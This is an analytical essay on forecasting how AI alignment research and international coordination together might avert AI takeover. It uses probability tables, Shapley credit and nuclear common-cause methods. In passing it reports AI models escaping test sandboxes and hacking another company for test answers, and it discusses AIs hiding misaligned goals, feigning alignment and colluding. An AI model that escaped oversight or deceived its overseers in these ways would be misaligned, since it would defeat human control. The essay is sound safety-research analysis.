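A president deciding whether to seek a treaty has to forecast what alignment researchers will achieve, because a five-year pause is worth much more if they can use the time well. Alignment researchers, in turn, have to forecast whether countries will coordinate, because a developer in a close race may ignore their best method if it is slow. Two people who estimate the routes separately could therefore count the same work twice, or both leave it out.

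### What alignment needs from coordination

Alignment needs time, and Daniel Kokotajlo doubts that a few months would be enough. Engineers normally test a machine, see how it fails and repair it. But a very capable AI with the wrong goals might realise that it had them and hide them until hiding no longer mattered, as he explained in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise. Developers would probably also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart a training run with a different design, so the delays would add up.

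Developers must also be willing to accept the safety tax. Kokotajlo compares it to the cost of putting seat belts and airbags in a car, and thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed. Companies have a mixed record on this. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on aligning superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly broke the promise.

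Even plans that involve no international deal rely on some restraint. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes how a company might align its systems under Plan C, in which the leading lab gives up some of its lead to work on safety. It assumes that the company's leaders are willing to make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. Yet the AI Futures Project doesn't expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead or to slow down unilaterally. An estimate of alignment's chances based on the roadmap has to include the chance that the leading company would be willing to make such sacrifices.

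Finally, every developer capable of building a dangerous system has to use the safe method. Suppose that each developer independently has a 90% chance of using it, and that one careless developer is enough to cause a takeover. The chance that all of them use it is 81% with two developers, 35% with ten, and 4% with thirty. *AI 2040* proposes letting dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, so that nobody gains too much power, and relies on governments to enforce the same rules on all of them. Spreading the technology without that enforcement could make the last step of the alignment route much harder.

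### What coordination needs from technical work

Governments are unlikely to restrict a profitable technology without evidence that it is dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues quote an old interview in which Amodei said that industries did what the state wanted in wartime because they understood there was an emergency. With AI, he said, there was only "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in".

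There is now more evidence of danger to show governments. 80,000 Hours describes an OpenAI model that used unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment, then hacked another company to look for the answers to its test. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* reported that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's meeting. Evidence of danger can apparently get governments to talk, but at that meeting the two governments set no limits and agreed only on a channel for incidents and further talks.

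Company secrecy makes such evidence hard to collect. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, by an employee of the independent evaluator METR, describes how METR studied the risk of companies losing control of their AIs. METR sent the companies questions, but each one needed an obvious connection to that risk, so METR couldn't just ask them to describe their training in detail. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security without seeing the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

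The post favours the "total research transparency" in *AI 2040*, which would let outsiders see almost everything a company's own researchers can see. Scientists could then work out which practices were dangerous, and anyone could check whether a company had stopped using them. But companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Governments would probably have to be quite worried already to impose such a rule, so the evidence that first worries them would have to come from elsewhere.

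Coordination also needs ways of verifying compliance. Rodriguez and Cox say the first equipment for *AI 2040*'s deal would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten that the technology would take one or two years to get ready, so somebody has to build it before the governments need it.

A follow-up to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* lists work that remains to be done, including equipment that restricts existing data centres to running models and prevents their use for training. It also lists AI auditors that can inspect a project without revealing its secrets. Both governments would have to trust these auditors, so this part of verification depends directly on alignment.

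Coordination also needs a safe way to end a pause. Alexander gives several reasons a deal can't last forever. The main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades, but the last was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. If one side had hidden the 1.5% of chips that the *AI 2040* team thinks inspectors might miss, it could gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. Alexander also shares Matthew Barnett's worry that cheaper computing will make cheating easier. Alexander concludes that governments should plan to get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

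Alignment progress is the obvious condition for ending a halt, but the AI Futures Project mentions others, including lie detectors, copying human minds into computers and raising human intelligence. In a discussion of the scenario, one commenter argued that the best use of a long halt would be to make people smarter. Kokotajlo replied that a large rise in the intelligence of the whole population was almost impossible within 30 years. If he is right, ending a halt of one or two decades will mostly depend on alignment research.

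### The conditions behind four strategies

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of MIRI's governance team, describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. (Peter Barnett is not the Matthew Barnett who argued against indefinite pauses.) The table arranges the paper's conditions by who would have to meet them.

| Strategy | What developers and researchers must do | What states must do | Risk of losing control of AI |
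|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Find solutions robust enough to justify resuming, perhaps after decades | Agree on the danger, and monitor and restrict AI worldwide | Low |
| US national project | Keep a lead over other countries and align superintelligence during very fast progress | Avoid war and sabotage, and avoid an authoritarian takeover of the project | High |
| Light-touch regulation | Secure and align their systems while competing with one another | Little at first, although they probably won't stay out for long | High |
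| Threat of sabotage | Keep AI safe from terrorists but visible to rival states | See a dangerous project and disrupt it before it gives its owner a decisive advantage | Medium |

The national project is closest to relying on alignment alone. It still depends on how rivals behave, because China might attack the project before it succeeds. Barnett and Scher consider the project reckless. The halt is closest to relying on coordination alone, but they list "not a complete strategy" among its disadvantages, since humanity would still have to learn how to build AI safely. They rate the risk as low for a halt already in place and list the difficulty of achieving one separately, so the rating doesn't mean that seeking a halt is likely to work.

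They also distinguish a halt from an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt when governments decide to. States could build the switch before they agreed about the danger, and even someone who expects alignment to succeed could support it as insurance. A forecaster should therefore estimate the probability that the switch is built separately from the probability that it is used.

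The threat of sabotage may not remain an alternative to agreement for long. To rely on it, each state would need to see what its rivals were building and be able to stop them in time. Barnett and Scher think this could require so much coordination that the arrangement would come to resemble an Off Switch.

### The accident that didn't happen

Progress on one route can also weaken the other. If alignment research makes today's AIs behave well, voters and governments may see less need for a treaty. Cappelen and colleagues give an extreme example, which they call the Crucial Scenario. In 2030 a safety technology stops a powerful AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody stops companies from developing more capable AI. In 2040 they release a system that gets around the safety technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have banned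 AI research in time.

Preventing the accident does hidden harm if the accident would have led to a ban. Suppose, with invented figures, that losing the city would raise the chance of a ban from 10% to 30%, and that a ban would lower the risk of humanity's destruction by 20 percentage points. Preventing the accident then raises that risk by 4 points (20% of 20).

Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that anyone should let an accident happen, because preventing a particular accident might have almost no effect on the chance of a ban and would certainly prevent the direct harm. They add that an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if an AI clearly caused it and if engineers couldn't have avoided it with a small change to the system. Larger accidents are also more likely to lead to a ban, but they are rarer, and even huge numbers of deaths don't always bring one, as with cars, which kill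 more than a million people a year.

The scenario also assumes that people ignore a very near miss. Cappelen and colleagues accept that near-accidents might be enough to cause a ban. If the failed attack on the city raised the chance of a ban to 25%, the loss from preventing the deaths would be only 1 point in the example above. The attacks by AI agents that helped change Amodei's mind in 2026 are some evidence that events far less severe than the destruction of a city can persuade people, although no ban followed. Requiring developers to report near misses could preserve much of the warning without the deaths.

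The two routes still conflict over policy. Licensing is meant to prevent accidents by checking systems before release, while liability makes companies pay for damage afterwards. Cappelen and colleagues think that people who hope for a ban may have reason to prefer liability, because it is less likely to prevent the accidents that would lead to a ban. Most supporters of the alignment route would presumably want licensing.

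A deal that collapses can also harm alignment. Kokotajlo warns that after a few years the world might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. The AI Futures Project estimates that cutting research computing power to a tenth would slow the final acceleration towards superintelligence about sixfold (80% range 3.5 to 8). If the same relation held in reverse, ten times as much computing power would compress a year of progress into two months, leaving alignment researchers very little time. This is why *AI 2040* has each side prepare to destroy the data centres that the other built during the deal.

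### Adding up the futures with and without a deal

The formula used earlier for effort can also combine a forecast of politics with forecasts of safety:

P(success) = P(deal) × P(success given deal) + P(no deal) × P(success given no deal)

Success here means that no AI takeover happens by the chosen date. The first product is the share of all possible futures that have both a deal and success, and the second is the share that have success without a deal.

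By Greenblatt's figures, the chance of success is 93% under Plan A and 25% under Plan E. Suppose Plan A has a 10% chance of happening (an invented figure). If every other future were like Plan E, the total chance of success would be 9.3% + 22.5%, or about 32%. But the other futures also include Plans B, C and D, in which people do more for safety. If the average chance of success without Plan A were 60%, the total would be 9.3% + 54%, or about 63%. Political will too weak to produce an international deal can therefore still make a large difference to the total.

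In *AI 2040*, Eli Lifland gave Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding takeover if the United States attempts it. His figures for Plans B, C+, C and D range from 50% down to 25%. They average about 35% when weighted by the midpoints of the five authors' odds for each plan. Those odds run from 3% to 15% for Plan A.

| Chance of Plan A | Plan A and no takeover | Another plan and no takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
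| 3% | 2% | 34% | 36% |
| 9% | 6% | 32% | 38% |
| 15% | 11% | 30% | 41% |

These totals are rough because they combine one author's estimates of the outcomes with five authors' odds and ignore futures that fit none of the plans. Even so, the total hardly changes when the chance of Plan A is five times as large, and most of the successes happen without Plan A.

The result is different for someone more pessimistic about a race. Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even with Plan A, and the chance of avoiding takeover in a race at 10%. If we treat catastrophe and takeover as the same kind of outcome, assume a race whenever there is no deal, and give the deal a 20% chance (the top of the range in his interview), the total chance of success is (20% × 85%) + (80% × 10%), or 25%. About two-thirds of that comes from cases with a deal.

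Both products reflect both routes, so the first (6% in the middle row of the table) can't be read as coordination's chance, or the second (32%) as alignment's. Some of the futures with a deal would have gone well without one. If those futures are otherwise like the rest, 35% of them would have, so the deal itself adds only 9% × (72% − 35%), or about 3 percentage points. Even that gain depends on alignment researchers using the time well. Coordination can also do good without this particular deal, for example through an agreement between companies.

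The second product leaves out everything that alignment research achieves during a deal. It also includes the effects of luck, sabotage of China's AI programme, and slowdowns from domestic regulation. To see the error in an extreme case, suppose researchers are certain to find a perfect alignment method that every developer will use, and governments are 90% likely to sign a pointless treaty. The first product is then 90% and the second 10%, although the good outcome is due entirely to alignment.

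The formula also shows how much substitution could matter. Suppose a new alignment method raises the chance of success by 5 points both with and without a deal, but reassures governments so much that the chance of a deal falls from 9% to zero. With Lifland's figures, losing that chance of a deal lowers the chance of success by about 3 points, so the method is still worth having. With Kokotajlo's figures and a 20% chance of a deal, the loss would be 15 points, and the same method would do more harm than good. It might be sensible to publish the method along with its limits, since the harm comes from governments being reassured and not from the method itself.

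### How much would more time help?

How much a deal changes the chance of success depends mostly on what people expect extra time to achieve. Kokotajlo thinks solving alignment will probably take more than a year, and that with only human researchers even a decade probably wouldn't be enough. But he finds it plausible that a billion human-level AIs, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could solve it in a few years if they were aligned and weren't deceiving anyone. Barnett and Scher think alignment may take decades of dedicated research. One commenter on the scenario thought we could be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon.

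Others, such as Nora Belrose, expect delay to achieve little because alignment researchers need capable systems to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe a second reason, which is that capable AIs can do some of the research. If a slowdown halves the speed of both AI progress and safety research, researchers have twice as much time but need twice as much, so they are no better off.

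The pause at expert-level AI in *AI 2040* is meant to break this link. During the pause, AI stops becoming more dangerous, while researchers have strong systems to study and work with. A year's delay at that stage could therefore be far more useful than a year's delay with weaker AIs, unless the AIs are already capable enough to fake the research.

Supporters of the same plan can also have very different amounts of research in mind. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten of investing tens of billions of researcher-years in alignment once people can trust the AIs, while Lifland's comparison assumed one million researcher-years under Plan A. They may be counting different stages of the work, but a forecaster asked about "ten more years" needs to know which amount to assume.

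Even a precise forecast of the benefit may not apply to people with different starting points. One participant in an online discussion guessed that ten extra years might raise the chance of solving alignment by about 25 points, from 1% to 26% or from 50% to 75%. He thought that adding points might be reasonable here because people had done so little work on the problem, though multiplying is usually better. If ten years tripled the odds instead, 50% would still become 75%, but 1% would become only about 3%. (Odds of 1 to 99 would become 3 to 99.)

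The two methods give the same result for someone who starts at a 50% chance of success, but for someone who starts at 1%, a ten-year slowdown adds 25 percentage points by one method and 2 by the other. A strong pessimist who expects the smaller gain has little reason to settle for ten years and may prefer a halt with no fixed end. That person can agree with an optimist about how fast researchers work and still disagree about which treaty is worth signing.

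### Sharing the credit

When both routes contribute, people may still want to know how much credit each deserves. Suppose governments and funders can support serious programmes of alignment work and coordination work, and the chance of avoiding takeover is as follows (all figures are invented):

| | No coordination work | Coordination work |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment work | 20% | 30% |
| Alignment work | 50% | 80% |

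Alignment work alone adds 30 points and coordination work alone adds 10, but together they add 60. The extra 20 points come entirely from each making the other more useful. For instance, an agreement gives researchers time to develop an alignment method, which then lets the agreement end safely.

The Shapley method divides the 60 points by adding the programmes in each possible order and averaging what each one adds. If alignment comes first, it adds 30 points, and coordination then adds another 30. If coordination comes first, it adds 10 points, and alignment then adds 50. Alignment's average is (30 + 50) / 2 = 40 points, and coordination's is (10 + 30) / 2 = 20. Neither programme gets credit for the 20% chance of success that exists without them.

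This split is useful when people have already decided to pursue both programmes and need to divide something between them. For example, donors could use it to divide a prize for lowering the risk, giving two-thirds to the alignment researchers and one-third to the people who secured the agreement. Without such a rule, each group could truthfully claim that at least 30 points depended on its work, and the two claims would total 80 points when the programmes together added only 60.

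The Shapley split is a poor guide to what to fund next. If alignment work will go ahead anyway, a new donor can add 30 points by paying for coordination, rather than the 20 that the split credits to it. If nobody ever does alignment work, the same donation adds only 10. Coordination contributes 10 + 20*q* points, where *q* is the chance that the alignment programme goes ahead, so its contribution matches the Shapley figure only when *q* is 50%. The donor also needs to know what each programme costs and whether a small grant buys a proportional share of its benefit.

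The result also depends on how we divide the work. Suppose we split the alignment programme into research and adoption by developers, and neither achieves anything without the other. There are now three contributors and six possible orders. Research and adoption get about 22 points each, and coordination's credit falls from 20 points to about 17, even though the chances of avoiding takeover have not changed.

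## Are the two routes likely to fail together?

Even if progress on one route had no effect on the other, both could fail for the same reason, such as AI improving too quickly for researchers and diplomats to keep up. So knowing each route's chance of success isn't enough to work out the chance that at least one works.

Suppose the alignment route has a 60% chance of failing and the coordination route an 80% chance, where a route fails if it would not be enough by itself to prevent takeover. If the failures are independent, meaning that one gives no information about the other, the chance that both routes fail is 60% × 80%, or 48%, and the chance that at least one works is 52%. Without assuming independence, the chance that both fail could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

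To see why, imagine 100 equally likely futures. Alignment fails in 60 of them, so both routes can't fail in more than 60. Alignment works in the other 40. Even if coordination fails in all of those, 40 of its 80 failures are left over, and they must fall in futures where alignment fails too. If *a* and *c* are the two chances of failure and *j* is the chance that both fail, then

max(0, *a* + *c* − 1) ≤ *j* ≤ min(*a*, *c*)

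| | Least overlap | Independent | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 40% | 48% | 60% |
| Only alignment fails | 20% | 12% | 0% |
| Only coordination fails | 40% | 32% | 20% |
| Both work | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| At least one works | 60% | 52% | 40% |
| Correlation | −0.41 | 0 | 0.61 |

The last row is the correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no events:

*r* = (*j* − *ac*) / √(*a*(1 − *a*)*c*(1 − *c*))

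The numerator is the chance of joint failure minus what that chance would be if the two failures were independent. The denominator is about 0.196 in this example, so each extra 0.1 of correlation adds about two percentage points to the chance of joint failure. The correlation can't reach 1 because coordination is more likely to fail than alignment, so it must sometimes fail when alignment succeeds.

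Overlap between the two routes' failures matters more to optimists. Someone who gives each route a 10% chance of failing would expect both to fail in 1% of futures if the failures were independent, but in 10% if they always occurred together. Even if both routes failed, takeover might not follow, because two partial successes could be enough in combination, or humanity might be lucky.

### Fast progress

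The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029.

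Lifland and colleagues made the change mainly because of an estimate by METR, the independent evaluator, of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. They calculate from this estimate that AI is already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had a less than 4% chance.

Progress this fast would make both routes more likely to fail. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. Governments would have perhaps a year to negotiate, which may be too little time to prepare the equipment for verifying a deal. China could probably steal the method for training such a system, so governments would have to restrain a larger number of dangerous projects.

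The following example shows how much a common cause like this can matter. In it, fast and slow progress are equally likely, and the two failures are independent once we know the speed.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment fails | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Coordination fails | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Both fail | 85.5% | 19.5% | 52.5% |

The overall chances of failure are still 60% for alignment and 80% for coordination, but both routes now fail in 52.5% of futures instead of 48%, a correlation of about 0.23. Coordination is also a weaker backup, because it works in only 12.5% of the futures where alignment fails, compared with 20% of all futures.

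A forecaster who becomes nearly certain of fast progress should consider joint failure more likely but the correlation weaker. If fast progress is 90% likely, alignment fails in 84% of futures and coordination in 92%. Both fail in about 79%, less than two points above the 77% expected if the two failures were independent. Correlation of this kind comes from uncertainty about whether progress will be fast, so two forecasters can reasonably give different figures for it.

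"Speed" must also mean how fast AI would advance without an agreement. A successful treaty slows AI down, so a forecaster who sorted futures by AI's actual speed would partly be sorting them by whether coordination had worked.

### Rivalry and weak institutions

Intense rivalry discourages developers from investing in safety and states from holding back. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the economist David Tan (2025) models a race in which a disaster would hurt both sides equally, and finds that the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision to go first.

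A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. The first side to deploy powerful AI gains 10 units if all goes well, but there is a 40% chance of a disaster in which each side loses 100. Going first has an expected value of 60% × 10 − 40% × 100, or −34. Letting the rival go first has an expected value of −40, because the disaster is just as likely and the side that waits gains nothing. If each side would lose 200 in a disaster instead, the values are −74 and −80, so going first is still better by six units. Both sides would do best if neither deployed, because each would then get 0.

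This depends on each side expecting the other to deploy anyway. Tan contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who study the choice before a race begins. They find that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first. The outcome depends largely on whether governments think the race can still be stopped. Tan also finds that sharing the prize could remove the incentive to rush. In the simplified version, a side would gain nothing by going first if the winner had to give the loser half. That would help both routes, though the rivals would first have to agree to share.

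The third common cause is institutional weakness. Michael Dickens argues in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* (2026) that a world able to solve alignment deliberately would look much more competent than ours. Dickens's example of competence is the Apollo programme, whose engineers ran many simulations and planned for remote possibilities. Dickens thinks the response to AI looks more like the response to COVID. Investment in AI capabilities is more than 100 times investment in safety, and companies drop safety commitments that become hard to keep. By contrast, cryptographers usually spend two to five years trying to break a new algorithm before anyone relies on it.

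Dickens concludes that if alignment succeeds on the current course, it will be by luck, and can't see how the risk of extinction could be below 25%. The essay is about alignment, but some of its evidence applies equally to coordination, because companies that abandon voluntary promises and lobby against regulation are unlikely to be reliable partners in an agreement to slow down.

However, competence at one task is only limited evidence of competence at the other. A country can excel at engineering while competing with a rival, as the United States did when it undertook Apollo to beat the Soviet Union. If alignment turns out to be easy, even careless companies may manage it, which would make the two failures less closely connected. Dickens also acknowledged making strong claims with little justification.

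### Can misbehaving AI help diplomacy?

Some causes could make coordination more likely to work in the futures where alignment fails. For example, if alignment is hard, AI systems may misbehave in public before they are capable of taking over, and governments that see this may be more willing to make a deal.

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, alignment fails 90% of the time and coordination fails 70% of the time. If it is easy, alignment fails 30% of the time and coordination fails 90% of the time. The overall chances of failure are again 60% for alignment and 80% for coordination, but both routes fail in 45% of futures, three percentage points fewer than if they were independent.

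The attacks by AI agents that helped persuade Amodei to support a slowdown are some evidence of such an effect. By early September 2026, agents had escaped from their isolated test environments in three major incidents, according to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026). One was the July attack by OpenAI's models on the company Hugging Face. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He called the attack a "warning shot" that would probably require global collaboration. Other experts wanted more dialogue between the United States and China.

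But it is hard to separate the effect of these incidents from the effect of fast progress, which also influenced Amodei. The July incident is also ambiguous evidence about alignment. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and given them a hacking task, although it had not told them to attack Hugging Face. The support came mostly from companies and researchers, not governments.

Disasters have sometimes led to international agreements. The London think tank Chatham House points out that the Chernobyl disaster led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. It also notes that not every crisis changes how countries govern a technology. To estimate how often disasters lead to agreements, we would need to include the disasters that produced none. The Chernobyl conventions let countries keep running reactors, whereas an AI agreement might require them to give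 up the most profitable systems.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a warning does lead to cooperation. Countries shut down a dangerous AI system and delete every copy, and the United States and China then agree to measures such as limiting the size of training runs. But each government still fears that the other will keep racing, so they need a way to check compliance. A warning could make governments want a deal without giving them the means to enforce it.

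Some people who want to halt AI development doubt that warnings would help. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake and then let people shut it down. A clear disaster would almost certainly involve a much weaker AI, so the response might not address superintelligence. Governments might, for example, respond to an attack with an AI-designed biological weapon by tightening controls on laboratories. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, calls it a "fantasy" that a smaller disaster would bring the cause easy support (*The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, 2025). Tan expects warnings to fail because they don't reduce the winner's prize.

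Economic disruption might serve as another kind of warning. The philosophers Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that rapid automation could cause enough unrest to bring about a ban. If so, fast progress would harm alignment but help coordination. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this. They can think of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in a whole field, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, partly because of such worries when the law was passed. Unrest in the United States would also do little to change Chinese policy, and the more a country's economy used AI, the harder AI would be to remove.

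The evidence suggests that warnings can modestly increase support for an agreement, but only if the AI's misbehaviour is visible and there is time to act on it. An AI that hid its goals until it was powerful would give governments no such warning. Very fast progress could also leave too little time between the warning and the disaster.

### Risk that builds up slowly

A danger may also grow without causing an accident that alarms anyone. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, raised this problem in a commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, which multiplies the chances that four layers of protection fail. Vredenburgh distinguishes a decisive risk, such as nuclear war, from one that accumulates as AI spreads through connected political, economic and military systems.

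Her example is the banking system before the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks gradually reduced their cash reserves, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual shortages did not lead to stricter rules. Eventually the whole system became so fragile that a single shock could bring it down. AI might similarly make society fragile while each AI system seemed to work well. Engineers would then see no obvious failure to fix, and governments would have no accident to justify a ban.

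Vredenburgh also doubts that a general commitment to caution would help. Under the precautionary principle, governments should avoid policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Each new AI system may add too little risk to reach that threshold, even if together they far exceed it. She suggests testing how well society could withstand a shock from AI, much as central banks use stress tests.

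In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues say their model can include slow disasters because it covers thousands of years. If fairly weak AIs caused extinction over several centuries, for instance, the technical plateau layer would have failed. They also argue that an ideal decision-maker would take into account that this year's development makes later development harder to stop, and would impose a ban once the total risk crossed the threshold. But they agree with Vredenburgh that real governments would struggle to do this. They add that a ban in Europe alone would have little effect.

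The reply shows that the formula can handle gradual risk, but it doesn't make governments more likely to act in time. Forecasters who take gradual risk seriously should therefore think it more likely that both routes will fail. The size of that increase depends on the date by which they judge success, since a danger that takes centuries to build up would hardly affect a forecast for 2050.

### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

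The chance that the alignment route fails also depends on whether its methods fail together. A developer might use ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the techniques always fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses this example to explain why combining techniques might give much less protection than it appears to.

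They compare seven techniques:

- Human feedback: people rate an AI's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer.
- AI feedback: another AI does the rating, guided by written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system.
- Debate: two AIs argue before a human judge.
- Representation engineering: researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty.
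- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification: a person divides a hard task among weaker AIs, then uses the results to train a stronger one.

For each technique, Dung and Mai judge which of seven conditions would create a non-negligible chance of failure. They rely on published research and their own reasoning, not new experiments. The table shows how many techniques they mark as prone to fail under each condition.

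| Condition | Prone to fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't pay the safety tax | 2 | 1 |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | 4 | 1 |
| AI learns early to pretend to be aligned | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude with one another | 3 | 1 |
| Training on a narrow bad behaviour causes wider misbehaviour | 4 | 0 |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | 4 | 0 |
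| AI applies its alignment training in dangerous ways in new situations | 6 | 0 |

The three techniques that are cheapest to adopt (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation) share nearly all their weaknesses, so using all three adds little protection. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. If they could be combined, the main remaining threat would be dangerous behaviour in new situations, which would defeat both. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the technical weaknesses, but both have a high safety tax, so competing companies are unlikely to use them.

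Both routes could fail if developers and states are unwilling to accept slower or less capable AI for the sake of safety. That unwillingness could defeat two of the most promising techniques, and states that share it are unlikely to sign an international agreement. Sudden jumps in capability could also defeat several techniques and leave diplomats too little time to reach an agreement. Dung and Mai don't estimate how often coordination would fail, but they think political action is central to making developers more willing to accept this tradeoff. They also suggest that publicly funded projects might be able to use techniques that private companies avoid.

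Dung and Mai's table can't be turned into a correlation because it doesn't show how likely each condition is, or how often a technique would fail if the condition occurred. They call the analysis exploratory and say their lists are not exhaustive. Some entries are also debatable. For example, Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both.

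A less reliable safeguard can be the better backup if it fails for different reasons. Suppose alignment and a second technical programme each fail in 60% of futures, and the second fails in 90% of the futures where alignment does. Both then fail in 54% of futures. Coordination fails in 80% of futures, but in the example with fast and slow progress, it and alignment both fail in only 52.5%.

### Why nuclear engineers can measure this

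Engineers at nuclear power plants face a similar problem with backup equipment. Two pumps may both stop because of the same flood, design fault or maintenance error. A simple way to allow for this is the beta factor (β), the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables its partner. If each pump fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is approximately

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

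The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. If each pump has a 1% chance of failing and β is 10%, both fail about 0.11% of the time, nearly 11 times the 0.01% expected if the failures were independent.

*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the more detailed versions of this method that American engineers now mostly use. One version starts by recording how many components each failure event disabled. For one type of pump failure, about 1.1% of events in a group of two pumps affected both. In 1,000 such events, about 11 would disable both pumps and 989 would disable one. That makes 1,011 pump failures, of which 22 had a shared cause, so the beta factor is about 2%.

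Nuclear engineers have records from many similar components over many years. No comparable records exist for alignment and coordination, because no AI takeover has happened and we can observe the two routes in only one world. Even the nuclear data are becoming scarcer. Ma and colleagues report 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, and they expect estimation to become increasingly difficult.

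Borrowing a beta factor from the nuclear industry wouldn't help us estimate how likely the two routes are to fail together. Ma and colleagues find that beta factors differ drastically even between pumps, valves and strainers within the same industry. The beta-factor formula also assumes that the two components are equally reliable and that shared causes only make joint failure more likely, while visible misbehaviour by AI could make it less likely.

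But forecasters can copy the practice of considering each cause separately. For the same type of pump failure, about 3.5% of events with an environmental cause affected both pumps, more than three times the overall share. A forecaster could estimate how likely very fast AI progress is, and how often each route would fail with and without it. These estimates would still be judgements, but other people could see which cause they disagreed about.

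Forecasters can also check their estimates for consistency by asking how likely coordination is to fail if alignment fails. If they put the overall chance of failure at 60% for alignment and 80% for coordination, the answer must be between 67% and 100%, and an answer of 80% means the two failures are independent. An answer of 50% is inconsistent with the earlier estimates, so the forecaster needs to revise at least one of the three figures.

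## How can both estimates be broken into steps evenly?

Estimating each shared cause of failure separately is a form of decomposition, which means splitting one hard probability into smaller ones and combining the answers. Estimators can also split a route into the steps it needs. If it needs A, B and C, the chance that all of them happen is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

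The formula extends to any number of steps, so a route's real chance of success doesn't depend on how finely someone describes it, though people's estimates often do. Someone who gives 80% to any step that will probably succeed gets 64% for a route described in two steps and 26% for the same route divided into six. If 64% were right, the six steps would have to average about 93% each, and few people raise their figures that much when the list gets longer.

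A writer could unintentionally favour alignment by describing it in two steps (researchers find a method, and developers use it) and coordination in six (leaders see the danger, agree on terms, get them ratified, find hidden chips, bring in other countries, and keep the deal going after the next election). Describing coordination in less detail than alignment would favour coordination.

Listing alternative ways to succeed pushes an estimate up. If a forecaster thinks of five independent ways to solve alignment and gives each a 10% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The same forecaster might give "some kind of international deal" a 20% chance without considering how many kinds there could be.

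### Missing branches

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how people react to an incomplete list. They used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes how they asked students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and to say how many delays each branch caused. One group saw six named causes and "all other problems". Two other groups saw only three of the named causes, so they should have counted delays from the missing ones under "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the test with car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

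| Group | Causes removed | "Other" on the full diagram | "Other" on the shorter diagram | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

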